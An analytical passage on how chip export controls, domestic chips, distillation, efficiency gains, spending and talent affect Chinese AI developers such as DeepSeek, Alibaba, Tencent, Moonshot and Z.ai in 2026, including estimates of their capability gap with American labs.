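Reports conflict about whether DeepSeek has begun training its next flagship on Huawei chips. In September, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called training on domestic chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets and expected Huawei to deliver the chips between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, according to The Standard. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) also describes the training as planned, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives 2027 as the target. But an AFP article in The Straits Times in late November says the training is reportedly under way.

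The 2027 date is more plausible for a full training run, because Huawei planned to launch the 950DT only in the last quarter of 2026. DeepSeek could already be running smaller tests.

Other companies appear to be at a similar stage. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading developers were exploring domestic chips but still relied on Nvidia, except for post-training large models and training small ones, such as Z.ai's GLM-Image. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, which Epoch AI thinks is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the companies' largest models.

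### Alibaba and T-Head's chips

On November 19, 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was already training the next generation of Qwen on T-Head chips. He also said that Alibaba's cloud platform was using domestic chips to serve models, according to ITHome's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026).

If Alibaba trains an entire flagship model this way, it will be better evidence that Chinese chips can train frontier models than anything DeepSeek has done with Huawei's. But Wu's statement could also mean that Alibaba will use T-Head's chips only for post-training, or alongside Nvidia's. Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max three days earlier, so he probably meant Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5. Alibaba expects these models to grow to 5–10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen 3.8 Max, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares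 jump 5%* (2026).

T-Head's most powerful chip, the V900, won't enter mass production until 2027, so current training probably uses older chips. Wu expects new capacity in 2027 and 2028 to make the pace of new models "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). He has warned that Alibaba's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times.

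### Tencent's slower updates

Tencent was short of computing power before the US rule on rental. *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the Tencent executive Dowson Tong wrote in August 2026 that a severe shortage had slowed the company's model training and products. After the US released the rule in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably slow development of the next Hunyuan model.

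Tencent expects much less trouble with serving models. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that its cloud business mainly runs finished models and that its newer models need a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

Tong was answering criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, so he had a reason to blame the chip shortage. Tencent's behaviour is better evidence, since in 2025 it kept scarce chips for its own use instead of renting them to customers, which held back its cloud business.

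Tencent still plans a much bigger model and is investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). Reinforcement learning at that scale needs the fast memory that Chinese chipmakers find hardest to supply.

### Delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects this six-month interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That could delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. If each major release takes a fixed amount of computing, a doubled interval implies that Moonshot would lose about half its computing power.

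This forecast comes from an unnamed person and describes a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. But it has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and the same person said capacity in China couldn't fill the gap.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The release was delayed, partly because American companies took measures to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, and the new US rule could push it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets this model match others three to four times as large.

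### The capability gap

Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, and by 7 months on average. Epoch AI also found that models with published weights, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of only 4 months in early 2026. Hindustan Times puts the Chinese gap before the November rule at around 6 months.

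Kimi K3 briefly made the gap look smaller. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a coding test in which it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That test covered only the parts of websites and apps that users see. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Ball judged K3 equal in coding sessions to the best public models of early 2026, which implies a gap of about four to six months.

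Percentages can also understate the gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). But a small difference in scores can take months to close, especially on a test where the best models all score near the maximum.

The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that it could reach nine months. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The November rule can't explain this difference, because both companies trained their models before it took effect. Artificial Analysis had also just added tests that Chinese models do worse on.

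### Efficient designs

Chinese developers have found ways to get more from each chip. Moonshot says two changes to the model's architecture made Kimi K3 roughly 2.5 times as efficient as K2, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that scarcity forced Moonshot to innovate, and that a small laboratory with good judgement can greatly reduce the computing needed for a frontier model.

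Moonshot's success is only weak evidence that export controls don't matter, because the company trains on rented foreign chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis praised K3's design but also pointed out how easily Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. The Decoder reports that K3 costs nearly as much to run as GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging $0.94 per task compared with $1.04, partly because it generates so many tokens. This makes it less useful to a company that is short of chips for serving users.

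Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made an early case in *Whack-a-Chip* that software could defeat controls on hardware. They showed that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on the export-compliant H20 chip, using a mixture-of-experts design, a sixteen-bit number format and software that splits a model across many chips. The model was competitive with other open-weight models.

But Google developed that number format and Microsoft published the software, so American developers had both too. Gupta and colleagues also describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed is only about a sixth of the H100's. Tencent would therefore have needed many more chips than they imply.

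### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It favours the company that is behind, because the leader has already paid to develop the stronger model. Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. The American model Olmo 3 used distillation and beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for only part of that saving.

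Distillation doesn't need much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But small models can't learn everything a larger model can do. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

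Companies disagree about how much Chinese models have benefited from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September Anthropic said it had found nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot said the gains in its K3 model came from the model's architecture. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said distillation alone couldn't explain K3's results.

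Distillation could still have contributed to them. According to The Business Times, a person with knowledge of Moonshot said that American safeguards had slowed its development and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is right, distillation has saved Moonshot enough work that losing it causes delays, and chip controls don't account for all of the delays in late 2026.

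### Whether efficiency removes the constraint

An improvement that helps both countries equally does not change the ratio of their computing power. If an American laboratory has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, the American laboratory still has a tenfold advantage. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese developers more than American ones.

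Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms make up for Chinese companies' limited computing power, because American companies also have excellent researchers and can test more ideas. Copying goes in both directions, especially when Chinese companies publish their models. Even a follower that copied an idea instantly would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. Of the methods Epoch AI considers, only distillation clearly favours the follower.

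A simple calculation shows how a tenfold gap in computing power can produce a gap of only months in capability. Suppose that a leading laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did, and that better methods triple what each operation achieves. Its effective computing power then grows 12-fold a year. If capability depends only on effective computing power and both sides use the same methods, the follower's delay is

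months behind = 12 × ln(gap in effective computing power) ÷ ln(12).

| Situation | Effective gap | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gap in computing power | 10 | 11 |
| Distillation triples the follower's efficiency | 3.3 | 6 |
| The follower also loses half its computing power | 6.7 | 9 |

The tripling of efficiency in both places is an assumption, so the results aren't a forecast. They show why Chinese models could be only six months behind even if chips still mattered a great deal. In this example, losing half the supply adds about three months to the gap, and losing distillation adds about five.

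Computing power could become more important as AI systems do more of the AI research. A company with more chips could then run more of these systems, and its lead over a rival might grow even if the ratio between their computing power stayed the same.

### Electricity, money and talent

Electricity is the least likely of these factors to be holding China back. Mint reported in 2025 that the country had spare grid capacity and could build data centres very quickly, but lacked a domestic source of computing power.

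The gap in spending matters more. *Tencent Q1 revenue miss heightens pressure for AI payoff* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, an average of about $175 billion each. Alibaba's target is more than $50 billion over three years, or about $17 billion a year, roughly a tenth of that average. The difference may come partly from a shortage of chips to buy, and partly from weaker revenue and investors' doubts about when AI will pay off.

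Tencent's spending suggests that large companies lack chips more than money. Its capital expenditure was 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 79 billion in all of 2025, but it still reports a chip shortage. Wu also says supply chain problems limit how fast Alibaba's cloud business can grow.

Start-ups may be short of both chips and money. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on H800s would take about 94 million chip-hours and cost $190 million, assuming 16-bit speed, 30% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. MiniMax, a start-up, spent $141 million on all its R&D computing in a year. More chips on the market would help MiniMax only if they also became cheaper or if investors gave it more money.

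China has many skilled AI researchers, and Moonshot built Kimi K3 with only about 300 employees. But American companies can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–$200,000 at DeepSeek, and that American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

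The supply of talent also depends partly on the supply of chips, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. A Shanghai-based investor told Hindustan Times that some of China's best engineers could leave the country if they can't get enough computing power.
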